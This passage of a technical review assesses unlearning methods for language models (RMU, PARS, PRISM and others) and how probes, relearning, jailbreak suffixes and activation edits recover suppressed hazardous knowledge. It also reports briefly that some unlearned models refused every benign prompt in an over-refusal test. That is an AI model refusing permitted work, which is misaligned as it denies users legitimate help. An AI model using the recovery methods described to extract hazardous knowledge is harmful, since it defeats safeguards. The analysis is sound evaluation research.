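RMU, which Li and colleagues published with the WMDP benchmark, is a well-known case of indirect coupling because it trains on the hidden states that a probe will later read. Linear probes find almost nothing in models unlearned with RMU, but other tests on the same kind of model find a good deal. It is harder to tell how much of that is surviving knowledge, because some of these tests could have introduced the answers.

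### How RMU works

RMU tries to make the hidden states at one layer $\ell$ useless on hazardous text and leave them alone on everything else. Before training, the researcher draws a random vector $u$ of length 1, which stays fixed from then on. The loss is

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\text{forget}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - c\,u\big\|^2\Big] + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{retain}}\Big[\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t \in x}\big\|M_{\text{updated}}(t) - M_{\text{frozen}}(t)\big\|^2\Big],$$

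where $M(t)$ is the hidden state at layer $\ell$ for token $t$ of the text $x$, and $c$ sets the length of the target. The first term pulls every token of the forget text towards the same point, $cu$. The second penalises any departure from the original model's hidden states on the retain text.

Li and colleagues wanted a method that could unlearn a whole subject from limited samples, so they did not train on the WMDP questions. Their forget text came from biology papers and GitHub documents on cybersecurity. They used Wikipedia articles as the retain text, because text closer to the hazardous subjects risked teaching the model what it had just unlearned. They updated only the weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it. Unlearning lowered the accuracy of Zephyr-7B, an open model, from 63.7% to 31.2% on the biology questions and from 44.0% to 28.2% on the cybersecurity questions.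 Guessing would score 25% on either set. The model's accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by only one point.

If the first term reached zero, every token of a hazardous question would have the hidden state $cu$. No decoder, linear or nonlinear, could read anything from a vector that never varies. The later layers couldn't recover the question either, because they would receive the same vector at every position.

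Real training stops short of that. Suppose the hidden state ends up as $h' = cu + 0.1\,s\,w$, where $s$ is again $+1$ for Tromsø and $-1$ for Bergen, and $w$ is a unit vector at right angles to $u$. The leftover term adds only 0.01 to the loss, but a linear probe can still read $s$ from it without error. The probe needs weights ten times as large as it would for a full-sized signal to give equally confident answers, so a probe trained briefly, or with a penalty on large weights, may stay close to a constant guess. RMU's loss limits the size of the leftover term regardless of whether a probe can read it.

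The information left in the hidden state is harder for the model's later layers to use than for the probe. Each layer first rescales its input to a fixed length, so if $cu$ is 20 times as long as the rest of the hidden state, the rest reaches the layer at about a twentieth of its usual strength. Li and colleagues give a similar explanation, that longer hidden states in early layers are hard for later layers to process.

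In an informal research note, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, Arditi and Chughtai (2024) examined the published RMU version of Zephyr. On hazardous prompts, its hidden states diverge sharply from the original model's at the start of layer 8, where their length also jumps. The model then writes gibberish. They interpret this to mean that RMU adds a large random vector when the context is hazardous and otherwise does roughly nothing.

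RMU also leaves most of the model's weights unchanged. In this version of Zephyr, it updated at most three of the 32 layers, and the 24 layers after them are untouched. Any hazardous facts stored in those 24 layers are still there, so RMU can at most stop the model from retrieving them.

### What the original linear probe measured

Li and colleagues tested their models in two separate ways. In the question-answering test, they compared the output logits, the model's final scores for the tokens A, B, C and D, and took the highest as the answer. They also tested the hidden states with a linear probe, because the hidden states may contain knowledge that the logits don't show. The probe's accuracy was only "slightly better than random".

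A four-way probe of this kind predicts which option is correct, and that depends on the order of the options as well as on the fact. Take a version with two options and two towns. Let $a$ be $+1$ if Tromsø is option A and $-1$ if it is option B, and suppose that the hidden state stores $s$ and $a$ in two coordinates. Option A is correct exactly when $s \cdot a = +1$, so the four equally common cases are:

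| Author's birthplace | Option A | Stored pair $(s, a)$ | Correct option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tromsø | Tromsø | $(1, 1)$ | A |
| Bergen | Bergen | $(-1, -1)$ | A |
| Tromsø | Bergen | $(1, -1)$ | B |
| Bergen | Tromsø | $(-1, 1)$ | B |

This is the four-point code from earlier, so no linear probe for the correct option has a lower loss than a constant guess, although a linear probe for the *town* would be right every time.

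In an ordinary model, some layer has to match the fact to the options before the model can answer, and a linear probe can read the option from that layer onward. RMU disrupts the hidden states early, so this matching may never happen. The clean probe result rules out a model that computes the right option but doesn't output it. But it doesn't show that the hidden states contain no hazardous facts, because a linear probe could miss facts that the model has not yet matched to an option.

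### Reading free text from hidden states

Reisizadeh and colleagues attached their generative probe, a trainable copy of the output layer, to one layer of each unlearned model at a time. They computed the loss only on the answer tokens and trained for up to 50 passes through the data, ending early if the probe stopped improving.

To answer a held-out question, the probe outputs a token, the model adds it to the text and computes a new hidden state, and the process repeats. The probe applies a linear function to the hidden state, but the model's layers process the growing answer at every step, so the whole procedure is not linear.

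They ran this on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark and model | Methods tested | How they scored an answer | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| TOFU, Llama 3.2 1B | RMU and two methods that train on outputs | Whether it implies the correct answer, according to a separate language model | Almost all methods leak more from hidden states than in their output |
| MUSE news articles, Llama 2 7B | Five methods that train on outputs | Word overlap with the article or the correct answer | Article text is almost absent from the output, but probes recover much of it at several layers |
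| WMDP biology, Zephyr-7B | RMU and three methods that train on outputs | Hazardous content from 1 to 4, according to a language model | RMU leaks substantially more than its multiple-choice score suggests |

The WMDP result is most relevant to RMU. Reisizadeh and colleagues cite an earlier paper in which multiple-choice accuracy was 31.2% after RMU, 41.6% after SimNPO (a simplified form of negative preference optimisation), and 42.5% after negative preference optimisation itself. By that measure RMU removed the most knowledge, but under generative probing it was the more vulnerable method. They conclude that linear probes can fail to capture the knowledge that remains.

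They also call generative probing a strictly stronger measure of leakage than classification, which isn't true in general. A model may pick Tromsø from a list even when it can't produce the name unprompted, and the same may be true of a probe on its hidden states.

#### Could the probe have learned the answers?

A generative probe has many weights to fit. For the TOFU model, the copied output layer has about 260 million, but the probe trains on only 320 of the 400 forget-set questions. If the researchers split the questions at random, the training data included about 16 of the 20 questions about each author. One of those answers might mention that an author named Daria Holm grew up in Tromsø. The probe could learn to produce "Tromsø" whenever the hidden state identifies Holm, and then answer a held-out question about her birthplace correctly because it had already seen the fact in training.

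The probe can also learn the form of the answers. The correct answers to the MUSE questions are short keywords, so a probe trained on 80 of them learns to write short keywords. On WMDP, partly hazardous content can raise the graded score. An RMU model writes gibberish on hazardous topics, so a probe that learns to write fluent biology may score higher than the model even if it supplies none of the specific facts.

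Comparing the probe with the model's own output is unfair because only the probe has been trained on forget-set answers. Training the probe amounts to a small relearning test in which only one matrix is updated. Song and colleagues' relearning test uses a retain-only reference model to show how much the training itself taught. Reisizadeh and colleagues instead compare the unlearned models only with the original model, even on TOFU.

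In one of their output tests, they sampled many answers to each TOFU question and measured how much of the forgotten content appeared within 64 attempts. The original model scored 84.3 and the RMU model scored 96.7. Unlearning can't have added knowledge of TOFU's fictional authors, so something else must have raised the score. More varied guessing is a plausible cause, and a model never trained on those authors might score highly for the same reason.

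The comparison between methods is somewhat more reliable. Every probe on WMDP was presumably trained on the same questions, so what it could learn from them doesn't by itself explain why RMU leaked more than the other methods. But the methods also differ in how much they damage the model in general. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, an informal study of six unlearned versions of Llama 3 8B, found that the one unlearned with negative preference optimisation wrote incoherent text whatever the prompt. If the Zephyr models were similarly damaged, a probe would write worse answers from them even with all the hazardous knowledge intact.

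The probe's layer matters too. If RMU changes only layers 5 to 7, a probe at layer 4 reads the same hidden states as in the original model, so its score can't measure the effect of unlearning. A high score after layer 7 would be more informative if a model without the knowledge scored lower at the same layer.

Generative probing has shown that a decoder with modest training can extract relevant text from these hidden states, but not how much of that text comes from knowledge that survived unlearning. Measuring that requires the kind of controls that every strong decoder needs.

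### Other prompts

In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods*, Jang, Hossain and colleagues (2025) used only linear probes but varied the prompt. They tested eight unlearning methods on altered WMDP biology questions, for example ones rewritten as poems or translated. They also trained linear probes at different layers of the Zephyr models unlearned with RMU and with ELM (Erasure of Language Memory).

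For RMU, the results matched those of Li and colleagues. The probes recovered nothing meaningful, and no altered prompt raised the model's accuracy by much. ELM did worse. One altered prompt raised the Zephyr model's accuracy from about 30% on the original questions to 57.3%, compared with 66.5% before unlearning. Linear probes could also recover the answers with that prompt. Three other models unlearned with ELM showed the same weakness, with accuracies between 47% and 59%.

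ELM clearly shows the change of place described earlier. A prompt that the unlearning had not covered was enough to find the knowledge, without a stronger decoder. An auditor who ran linear probes only on the original wording would have been badly misled about whether the knowledge remained.

RMU's near-chance average also combines two groups of questions with different accuracies. The Zephyr model replied with a bare letter to 37% of the original questions and got 39% of those right. On the other 63%, where it wrote something else, its highest-scoring letter was right 25% of the time, which is chance. The overall accuracy was 30%. Perhaps RMU disrupted the model less on the questions it still answered with a letter, or perhaps those questions were easier. A probe's accuracy is also an average over questions, so "slightly better than random" could mean that the probe recovers a little information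 on every question or quite a lot on a few.

Jang and colleagues conclude that RMU removes knowledge robustly. Their tests support this conclusion when someone can only send prompts and see the results. They also cite earlier work that restored unlearned capabilities by editing a model's activations, which someone limited to prompts cannot do.

### Changes inside the unlearned model

Arditi and Chughtai tested whether the RMU version of Zephyr could still use its hazardous knowledge once the added vector no longer overwhelmed the rest of its activations. Their intervention recovered about 71% of the accuracy lost on WMDP biology and about 45% of that lost on cybersecurity. Applied to Li and colleagues' figures, these recovery rates would raise accuracy from 31% to about 54% in biology and from 28% to about 35% in cybersecurity.

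The intervention was the same for every question, so it can't have supplied the answers. The result is therefore better evidence that knowledge survived than one from a generative probe, which has millions of trained weights and could have supplied the answers itself. However, the result came from a few days' work on a single model.

Some of the recovery probably isn't hazardous knowledge, though. Once the model is coherent again, it can use ordinary biology to rule out bad options, which it couldn't do while it was writing gibberish. On one sample question, the altered model gave a fluent answer that contradicted the original model's. So 71% is better read as an upper limit on the knowledge this intervention recovered than as an estimate of it.

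The accuracy that did not return may reflect a deeper change. Arditi and Chughtai note that RMU's code modifies only the output side of each feed-forward block, which holds the value vectors described earlier. They suggest that RMU shifts the vectors activated by hazardous text towards the random direction, so the model loses whatever those vectors used to contribute. Their preliminary tests of this idea were inconclusive.

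*Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* repeated the experiment on Llama 3 8B, which scored 73.2% on WMDP biology before unlearning:

| Unlearning method | After unlearning | Best result after intervention | Share of the loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.0% | 53.9% | 57% |
| ILU-RMU, a variant of RMU | 34.3% | 57.9% | 61% |
| Negative preference optimisation | 26.6% | 56.4% | 64% |
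| IDK-AP | 34.9% | 42.1% | 19% |

Two other methods showed no confirmed recovery. Control interventions, some of them random, had no significant effect on any model, so the gains don't come from just any disturbance to the model. They don't come from a general improvement either, because MMLU accuracy stayed flat.

The study then had the models explain their answers, which few evaluations of this kind do. In a small sample of questions on which the intervention had changed the RMU model's answer, only 40% of explanations supported the correct option. Another 23% did not support the option chosen, and 37% contradicted it or made no sense. The variant did slightly better, with 47% supporting the correct option. Part of the incoherence comes from the unlearned model itself, because even on questions that the RMU model got right both before and after the intervention, only 63% of explanations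 supported the answer. The model unlearned with negative preference optimisation regained the largest share of its accuracy but still wrote incoherent text, so its 64% is very hard to interpret as knowledge.

Invented facts avoid some of these difficulties, because a model can't work them out from general knowledge. LUNAR, another method that trains on hidden states, retrains only one matrix to redirect them to a region where the model says it doesn't know the answer. After Llama 2 7B unlearned a set of invented legal contracts with LUNAR, it answered about 5% of the questions correctly at the first attempt, but gave the right answer at least once in 16 attempts for about 30%. Some of those may have been lucky guesses. Counteracting the redirection inside the model raised first-attempt accuracy to 45%, or to 100% with access to the original model's weights. These facts had clearly survived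 in the weights, though a small set of synthetic contracts is probably easier to recover than knowledge spread across a whole science.

How much these results count against RMU depends on what it was meant to do. Li and colleagues designed it mainly for companies that keep their weights private and can apply unlearning just before they release a model to users. They state that it does not address relearning in open models. Within those limits, the prompt tests by Jang and colleagues are fairly reassuring. But Li and colleagues added the linear probe because output tests can't show whether knowledge is gone from the model, and the interventions give strong reason to doubt the probe's clean result on that question.

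## What happens when the probe is part of the unlearning loss?

Unlike RMU, some methods put a probe or a similar readout into the loss itself. Models trained this way do better on some tests that the loss didn't include, such as relearning, but attackers can still recover much of the forgotten material.

### How PARS trains against its probes

The most direct example is PARS (probe-adversarial representation suppression). Reisizadeh and colleagues built it after their generative probes recovered text from models unlearned with other methods. PARS uses the min-max objective, with generative probes as the adversary.

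Take the forget text "Daria Holm was born in Tromsø". At each position, the probe at layer $\ell$ reads the hidden state for the text so far and predicts the next token. Its loss is

$$L_p^{(\ell)}(\theta,\phi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[-\tfrac{1}{|x|}\sum_{t}\log P_{\phi^{(\ell)}}\big(x_t \mid R_\theta^{(\ell)}(x_{<t})\big)\Big],$$

where $R_\theta^{(\ell)}$ is the hidden state and $\phi^{(\ell)}$ the probe's weights. Let $\phi^*(\theta)$ be the weights that give the lowest total loss over $K$ chosen layers. The model then minimises

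$$L_{\text{forget}}(\theta) + \alpha\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta) - \frac{\beta}{K}\sum_{\ell} L_p^{(\ell)}\big(\theta,\phi^*(\theta)\big).$$

Because of the minus sign, the loss is lower when even the best probes predict the forget text badly. The forget loss is negative preference optimisation (NPO), so PARS is NPO with a probe term added.

Reisizadeh and colleagues used four layers in each model. Counting from zero, these were layers 8, 10, 12 and 14 of the 16-layer Llama 3.2 1B for TOFU, and layers 24, 26, 28 and 30 of the 32-layer Llama 2 7B for MUSE. They set $\beta$ to 0.5 for TOFU and 0.75 for MUSE. Training took two hours longer than NPO alone on each benchmark, and used about 50% more GPU memory on TOFU and 15% more on MUSE. The size of the probes may explain the difference in memory. If each probe is a full copy of the output layer, the four probes have about a billion weights on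 the 1B model, nearly as many as the model itself, but about half a billion on the 7B model.

The effect of the probe term depends on how well the probes keep up with the model. A probe with all its weights at zero gives every token the same probability, so its loss is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.8 nats for Llama 3.2. The best probe can't do worse than that, which limits what the model can gain from the probe term. The loss of a probe that lags behind has no such limit. If the hidden states move so that its old weights confidently predict the wrong token, its loss can rise to 20 or 50 nats, which improves the training objective even if a refit probe could easily recover the text. Reisizadeh and colleagues do not state how many steps the probes take for each model step, so we can't tell how close they stay to $\phi^*$.

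Each probe is a linear predictor with one class per token, so training against even perfect probes would give at most linear guardedness, which means the average hidden state is the same no matter which token comes next.

The probe term also trains the model to do more than forget. It covers every token of the forget text, including words such as "was" and "in", which a model never trained on text about Holm would predict easily. The term keeps rewarding worse predictions even after the probe performs no better than it would on the retain-only reference model.

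### Results near the probe and far from it

The comparison with NPO nearly isolates the effect of the probe term. The table also includes SAM (sharpness-aware minimisation), which adds a penalty to NPO so that small changes to the weights are less likely to undo the unlearning. Lower is better in every row except the two retain-set rows.

| Test | Original | NPO | SAM | PARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
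| TOFU: answer implies the truth | 26.7 | 18.6 | – | 13.0 |
| TOFU: leakage within 64 samples | 84.3 | 75.9 | – | 73.7 |
| TOFU: overlap under a jailbreak suffix | 0.306 | 0.219 | – | 0.198 |
| TOFU: answer implies the truth, after relearning | – | 20.4 | – | 20.4 |
| TOFU: retain set | 30.9 | 29.6 | – | 34.7 |
| MUSE: verbatim recall | 56.3 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.9 |
| MUSE: knowledge recall | 63.7 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 40.1 |
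| MUSE: leakage within 64 samples | 96.4 | 90.9 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| MUSE: overlap under a jailbreak suffix | 0.175 | 0.113 | 0.096 | 0.093 |
| MUSE: verbatim recall after relearning | – | 41.5 | 41.3 | 26.8 |
| MUSE: knowledge recall after relearning | – | 50.1 | 50.1 | 45.3 |
| MUSE: retain set | 55.2 | 41.8 | 42.6 | 41.7 |

The test most similar to the training is another generative probe. Probes at layer 28 had correctly answered a question about Paul O'Grady's stag party for three other methods, but the probe on the PARS model wrote "2 Silicon Valley techies". Layer 28 is one of the four layers PARS trains on, so this is the kind of result PARS is meant to produce, though it comes from only one question.

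The model's own answers are not much further removed from what the probe term trains on. The output layer is a linear decoder, like the probes, and reads the layer just above the last one probed. NPO also already trains on it directly. On the model's answers, the probe term helped on TOFU, lowering the score from 18.6 to 13.0, but made almost no difference on MUSE.

Sampling 64 answers to each question uses the same output layer but also picks up less likely answers. On this test, PARS leaks 2 points less than NPO on TOFU and 10 points less on MUSE. Its leakage is still high, at 73.7 on TOFU and 80.6 on MUSE, although some of it may be lucky guessing, as with RMU.

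For the jailbreak, Reisizadeh and colleagues searched for a string of tokens that draws out the forgotten answers when added to the end of the prompt, then tested it on questions not used in the search. PARS did slightly better than the other methods. But on MUSE, even the original model scored only 0.175 out of 1 with this suffix, far below its recall without it. This is a weak test because the suffix seems to have disrupted the answers more than it extracted them.

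Relearning, here 75 fine-tuning steps on part of the forget set, is the test furthest from the training probe because it changes the weights. On TOFU the probe term brought no benefit, as PARS rose from 13.0 and NPO from 18.6, and both ended at 20.4. On MUSE, PARS ended about 14 points below both NPO and SAM on verbatim recall and 5 points below them on knowledge recall. The gain is larger on verbatim recall, which is closer to the probe loss, since that loss penalises predicting the articles word for word and doesn't include questions about them.

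The paper's text reports much larger effects than its tables show. Reisizadeh and colleagues write that, relative to SAM, PARS reduces verbatim recall after relearning by 61% and knowledge recall by 19%. The tables give 35% and 10%. They also describe forgetting on TOFU as perfect, though the table lists 13.0. They report an 82.7% cut in leakage within 64 samples, but a fall from 84.3 to 73.7 is about 13%.

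The tables still give reasonable grounds to think that PARS does more than hide text from its own probes. PARS matches or beats NPO against sampling, suffix search and fine-tuning, even though its loss includes none of them. If it had only moved the articles to where four linear decoders couldn't read them, it's hard to see why relearning on MUSE would have become so much less effective.

The case for removal is much weaker. Verbatim recall on MUSE rose from 0.9 to 26.8, almost half the original model's level, in 75 relearning steps. A test with a fixed number of steps also can't distinguish removal from deeper suppression, because a model that starts further from the answers takes longer to return to them. Reisizadeh and colleagues report no relearning results for the retain-only reference model, so part of the recovery could be new learning. They also don't report variation between runs,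 which matters when the gap is 2 points. PARS also kept more of the retain set than NPO on TOFU, 34.7 against 29.6. It isn't obvious why a term that penalises the forget set would improve retention, so the two runs may have differed in other settings too.

No result tests PARS with a type of probe that was not used in its training. Reisizadeh and colleagues used only generative probes on PARS models and ran PARS only on TOFU and MUSE, so they did not include even the linear multiple-choice probe that Li and colleagues used on WMDP. A two-layer network trained on the same hidden states would be easy to add. The published results don't show whether the probe term made the text harder for all decoders to read or mainly for linear ones.

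### The membership score

One number in the TOFU results looks very different from the rest. A membership test tries to work out from a model's token probabilities whether a text was in its training data. The version used here, Min-K%++, gives each token the score

$$\frac{\log p(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the log-probabilities the model assigns at that position. It then averages the lowest 40% of the scores. The original model scored −1.8 and the other unlearned models between −3.1 and −6.3. PARS scored −104.6.

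A simplified case shows how extreme that is. Suppose the model gives the correct token probability $\delta$ and one wrong token all the rest. If the mean and standard deviation weight tokens by their probability, as in the standard version of the test, the correct token scores $-\sqrt{(1-\delta)/\delta}$. A score of −1.8 then corresponds to a probability of about 24%, and −104.6 to about 1 in 11,000. The reported figure is an average, so a few very extreme tokens could account for much of it. Still, the PARS model must sometimes be almost certain that the next token is not the one in the forget text.

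Reisizadeh and colleagues count a lower score as better unlearning, which is right only down to the score of a model that never saw the text. Such a model would still find most of the words in TOFU's biographies fairly predictable, because they are ordinary English. If a PARS model scores below that level only on forget-set texts, those low scores are the kind of privacy leak that MUSE penalises.

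The score may therefore be a sign of over-optimisation. NPO alone scored −3.6, so the extreme value appeared only when the probe term was added, and that term rewards the model for making a linear decoder give the correct next token a very low probability. A lagging probe would make the problem worse by removing the limit on the reward. This explanation is plausible but untested. Scoring the retain-only reference model on the same biographies would show what a model scores when it has never learned them. Scoring the PARS model on new invented biographies would show whether it has become worse at predicting the forget set specifically or biographies in general.

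### Defences against the logit lens

Researchers had used hidden-state readouts as training targets before PARS. *Can Sensitive Information Be Deleted From LLMs?* (Patil, Hase and Bansal, 2023) counts a fact as incompletely deleted if an attacker can get it into a short list of candidate answers. With 20 candidates allowed, attackers who could read the model's internals recovered 38% of facts deleted with ROME, a method that edits weights directly, and attackers who could only query the model recovered 29%.

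The internal attacks used the logit lens and took the highest-scoring tokens as candidates. Patil and colleagues then added objectives that penalise answers visible at intermediate layers to the editing procedure. The attacks' success rate fell from 38% to 2.4%.

The defence is trained against the same readout that the attack uses, so most of that fall in attack success is close to a training score. The logit lens is in effect a frozen probe, so rotating the hidden states can defeat it. Patil and colleagues also found that the defences gave some protection against attacks they were not designed for, which is better evidence. Augmenting the training data to defend against attackers who can only query the model did not work. The researchers suggest that deletion may resemble other security problems, where defences are always catching up with new attacks.

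In *REVS* (2024), Ashuach and colleagues use the same view of hidden states to edit the model. Their method finds the neurons that, viewed through the output layer, promote the tokens of a piece of private information, and edits those neurons so that the tokens rank lower. A logit-lens attack on the edited model then searches the same rankings that the edit lowered. They report that the method outperforms six baselines on real private data, including in resistance to extraction, but resistance to the logit lens is much weaker evidence of removal than resistance to an attack that reads something other than these rankings.

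PARS replaces this fixed lens with trained decoders. A simple rotation of the model's representations can no longer hide knowledge from the probes, as long as the probes adapt as the model changes. This may be why PARS could help against relearning, though no one has directly compared defences that use fixed lenses with those that use trained decoders.

### PRISM and its safe region

Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*, use a nonlinear but frozen probe. Their method, PRISM, averages a text's hidden states at one layer into a single vector. They train the probe, a small network with two hidden layers, to classify these vectors from the original model as undesired (forget set) or harmless (retain set). To make the probe more robust to small perturbations, they also train it on vectors shifted slightly in the direction that most increases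 its loss.

During unlearning the probe's weights stay fixed, and the model minimises

$$-\log p_{\phi}\big(\text{harmless} \mid h_\theta(x)\big)$$

on forget-set texts. This pushes their hidden states into the region that the probe calls harmless. The rest of the forget loss is NPO with sharpness-aware minimisation. PRISM also removes from each forget-set gradient the part that would conflict with the retain set.

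Hardening the probe gives only limited protection against evasion. The shifts used to harden it change each coordinate by 0.01, so in a 4,096-dimensional space their total length is 0.64, and unlearning can move the hidden states much farther. The more basic problem is the probe's labels, which separate the forget set from the retain set but not Tromsø from Bergen. Shifting the hidden states for every question about Holm into the harmless region by the same amount would satisfy the probe term but leave her birthplace as readable as before.

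Yan and colleagues measured the effect on the hidden states by computing how far each of 100 passages from the Harry Potter forget set lay from the boundary of the same fixed probe that PRISM trained against. They did not test a fresh probe. The median distance rose from 0.68 in the original model to 0.85 after PRISM, and the tenth percentile rose from 0.14 to 0.69. But SAM combined with NPO, which never trained against the probe, raised the tenth percentile to 0.61, about 85% of PRISM's improvement.

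The sign of these distances is also puzzling. Yan and colleagues describe a positive distance as lying on the harmless side, yet the original model's distances are positive even at the tenth percentile. If that description is right, the probe already classified more than 90% of the forget-set passages as harmless before unlearning. Either the sign convention differs from the description, or the probe was not detecting the material that unlearning was meant to remove.

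Relearning tests give better evidence. Yan and colleagues ran one on PRISM with and without the probe term. Both versions recalled nothing of the Harry Potter books at first. After 100 fine-tuning steps, verbatim recall rose to 6.8 with the probe term and 11.1 without it, compared with 99.7 for the original model. Knowledge recall rose to 33.0 with the term and 41.0 without it, compared with 45.9 for the original model.

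They also repeated the experiment with the probe at each of 12 layers. Knowledge recall after relearning ranged from 31.9 to 39.9, always below the 41.0 without a probe, so a real effect is fairly likely. Verbatim recall was much less consistent, and for five layers it was higher than without a probe. The published setting uses layer 32, which had one of the lowest values.

These gains don't carry over well to the news articles in MUSE. After 100 relearning steps, the PRISM model's verbatim recall was 56.0, close to the original 58.3, and its knowledge recall was 52.9, compared with 63.9 originally. SAM combined with NPO scored 53.3 and 55.9 on the same measures, so both models recovered most of the original recall.

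PRISM reduced Llama 2 7B's accuracy to about chance on both WMDP biology (from 48.9% to 25.1%) and MMLU (from 41.8% to 26.2%), so the model may simply have become bad at multiple-choice questions. It also refused every prompt in a set that Yan and colleagues use to check for excessive refusals, but so did the model trained with NPO without a probe. Ministral 8B stayed further above chance, but its accuracy still fell substantially, from 64.0% to 38.5% on MMLU and from 55.2% to 32.3% on biology.

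### A score that nearly repeats the loss

A method can also be coupled to its evaluation without any probe, if the score measures almost the same thing as a term in the loss. Mahmood, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Representation-Aware Unlearning via Activation Signatures*, try to make models forget public figures, mostly pop stars. For each person, they compute a signature, which is the difference between the model's average internal activations on prompts about that person and on other prompts. A temporary module shrinks hidden states along the signature's direction when they align with it strongly. They then train a small set of additional weights to reproduce the module's effect, so they can remove the module.

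One term in that training is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log\Big(1 - \sum_{v \in V_{\text{name}}} p_\theta(v \mid x, y_{<t})\Big),$$

which penalises the total probability of tokens from the person's name. Another penalises the original model's factual answers. For evaluation, Mahmood and colleagues use a score called EL10, which adds up the probability of as many as ten tokens associated with the person over the first ten steps of an answer and divides by the original model's total. When there aren't enough associated keywords, they fill the list with pieces of the name.

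EL10 is therefore very close to the training target. Mahmood and colleagues treat it as a proxy for internal activation, but they calculate it from output probabilities, not hidden states. It depends heavily on the loss terms that resemble it. In an ablation on Llama 3.1 8B, EL10 was 0.07 with the full loss, 1.28 without the name term and 1.10 without the factual term. But training didn't guarantee a low score. EL10 rose to 3.06 on a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and to 11.03 on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model, even though both rarely named the person.

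They also ran tests that are less like the loss. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B, ordered roughly from most to least similar to the loss. An alias is another name for the person. RWKU is an independent benchmark, and they used only the four people it shares with their own data.

| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EL10 (relative to the original model) | 1.00 | 0.04 | 96% |
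| Aliases produced when the prompt omits the name | 0.311 | 0.070 | 77% |
| Recovery by adversarial prompts | 63.9% | 20.2% | 68% |
| RWKU, question answering | 0.742 | 0.362 | 51% |
| RWKU, filling in blanks | 0.788 | 0.601 | 24% |

The less a test resembles the loss, the smaller the improvement. Part of this pattern may come from the tests' different scales, since a model that had never heard of Taylor Swift would fill in some blanks correctly but would rarely produce an alias. But extending the measurement from 10 steps to 30 also reduced the drop in the probability of the person's tokens, from 96% to 31%. The two scores may not count exactly the same tokens, but such a large gap suggests that training suppressed the start of an answer more than the rest.

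Even so, the distant tests show a real change. Adversarial prompts recovered less in all nine categories, including those that gave only an alias or a description, so the model had not merely learned to avoid a name. Recovery was still 33% for prompts in another language and 34% for prompts that pressed the model to answer. Mahmood and colleagues do not claim irreversible deletion, and they name adversarial fine-tuning as one method that might recover more.

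## Which decoders should be kept for verification, and how can they mislead?

Reisizadeh and colleagues checked PARS only with generative probes, the family they had trained it against. An independent check needs a decoder that shares little with the probes used in training and had no influence on which model the researcher kept. The decoder must also be good enough to find knowledge that is still in the model, and its score must not come from answers it learned from its own training data.

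### What an auditor can hold out

An auditor can hold out several parts of a check, and each guards against a different problem.

| Held out | What the auditor does | What this can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Refits the probe on the finished model | A rotation or shift of the hidden states |
| Family | Fits a kernel machine or a small network after training against linear probes | A change of code |
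| Layer | Probes layers that the loss did not read | Knowledge that now appears at another layer |
| Token position | Reads hidden states at the author's name, at the end of the question and during the answer | Knowledge that now appears elsewhere in the text |
| Prompt format | Uses unfinished sentences, multiple-choice questions or another language | Unlearning that works only for the original wording |
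| Facts | Fits the probe on some authors and tests it on others | Answers that the probe memorised |

Wehner and Fritz's held-out toxicity probes were linear, like the ones in their training loss, so they differed only in their weights. A held-out family should contain decoders that the training family lacks. A two-layer network can represent any linear probe, so if training really defeats the best two-layer network, it defeats every linear probe too, and testing linear probes adds no evidence. The held-out decoders can still be similar to the training ones. After kernel erasure, a polynomial kernel with different settings was enough to recover gender from word vectors.

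*Probe-Geometry Alignment* fits a linear classifier to the hidden states of several memorised texts and tests it on a held-out memorised text, so the classifier has to find a trace of memorisation that different texts share. The paper's unlearning method then trains against the direction this classifier uses. The classifier's accuracy falls below chance, but the two classes remain separable. Accuracy well below chance still counts as detection, so an auditor who looked only for a low score would wrongly record a success. A variant that trains on several token positions lowered the accuracy of a fresh linear probe, fitted to the average hidden state across positions, to chance at middle layers. This suggests that training on one position had left a readable trace at others. The variant also reduced the model's capability more.

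*Layer-Targeted Multilingual Knowledge Erasure in Large Language Models* (2026) holds out languages and applies the logit lens to models unlearned at different layers. When unlearning targeted layer 30, the lens still recovered about as much of the forget set as before. When it targeted layer 2, retain-set recall in Hindi, a held-out language, fell from 30.05% to 3.47%, so the unlearning had damaged the model's Hindi in general. At the paper's preferred layer, forget-set recall fell to 1.50% in English and 1.18% in Hindi, and the retained knowledge survived. This Hindi result is good evidence that the change wasn't limited to English prompts, but weaker evidence for the paper's conclusion that the knowledge had left the internal representations, because the logit lens is a frozen decoder and a rotation of those representations could hide the knowledge from it. The layer 2 result also shows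 why an auditor should run every decoder on the retain set, since failure there too indicates damage rather than selective forgetting.

### How a held-out probe is used up

A probe stops being held out once someone uses its score to choose a model. Suppose a researcher trains 20 versions of a model that all contain the same amount of knowledge, and a four-way probe has a true accuracy of 35% on each. With 400 test questions, the standard error is

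$$\sqrt{\frac{0.35 \times 0.65}{400}} \approx 0.024,$$

or 2.4 percentage points. The lowest of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard errors below the mean, so the best-looking version scores about 30.5%. Guessing would score 25%, so luck alone has hidden almost half of the leak. If all the versions answer the same questions, their errors will probably be correlated, which makes the effect smaller. With a correlation of 0.5, the lowest score would be about 32%.

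New questions correct this kind of luck. On another 400, the chosen version would score about 35% again. But new questions are less help if the versions really differ in how well this probe can read them. Suppose they still contain equal knowledge, but some happen to encode it in a form that suits the probe badly, so that their true probe accuracies have a standard deviation of 4 points around 35%. The expected scores for the version with the lowest result are then:

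| Check on the chosen version | Expected accuracy |
|---|---|
| The probe and questions used to choose it | 26.3% |
| The same probe on new questions | 28.6% |
| A different probe family on new questions | 35% |

(The last row assumes that the second family's difficulties are unrelated to the first's.) The first score is close enough to chance that most people would call it clean.

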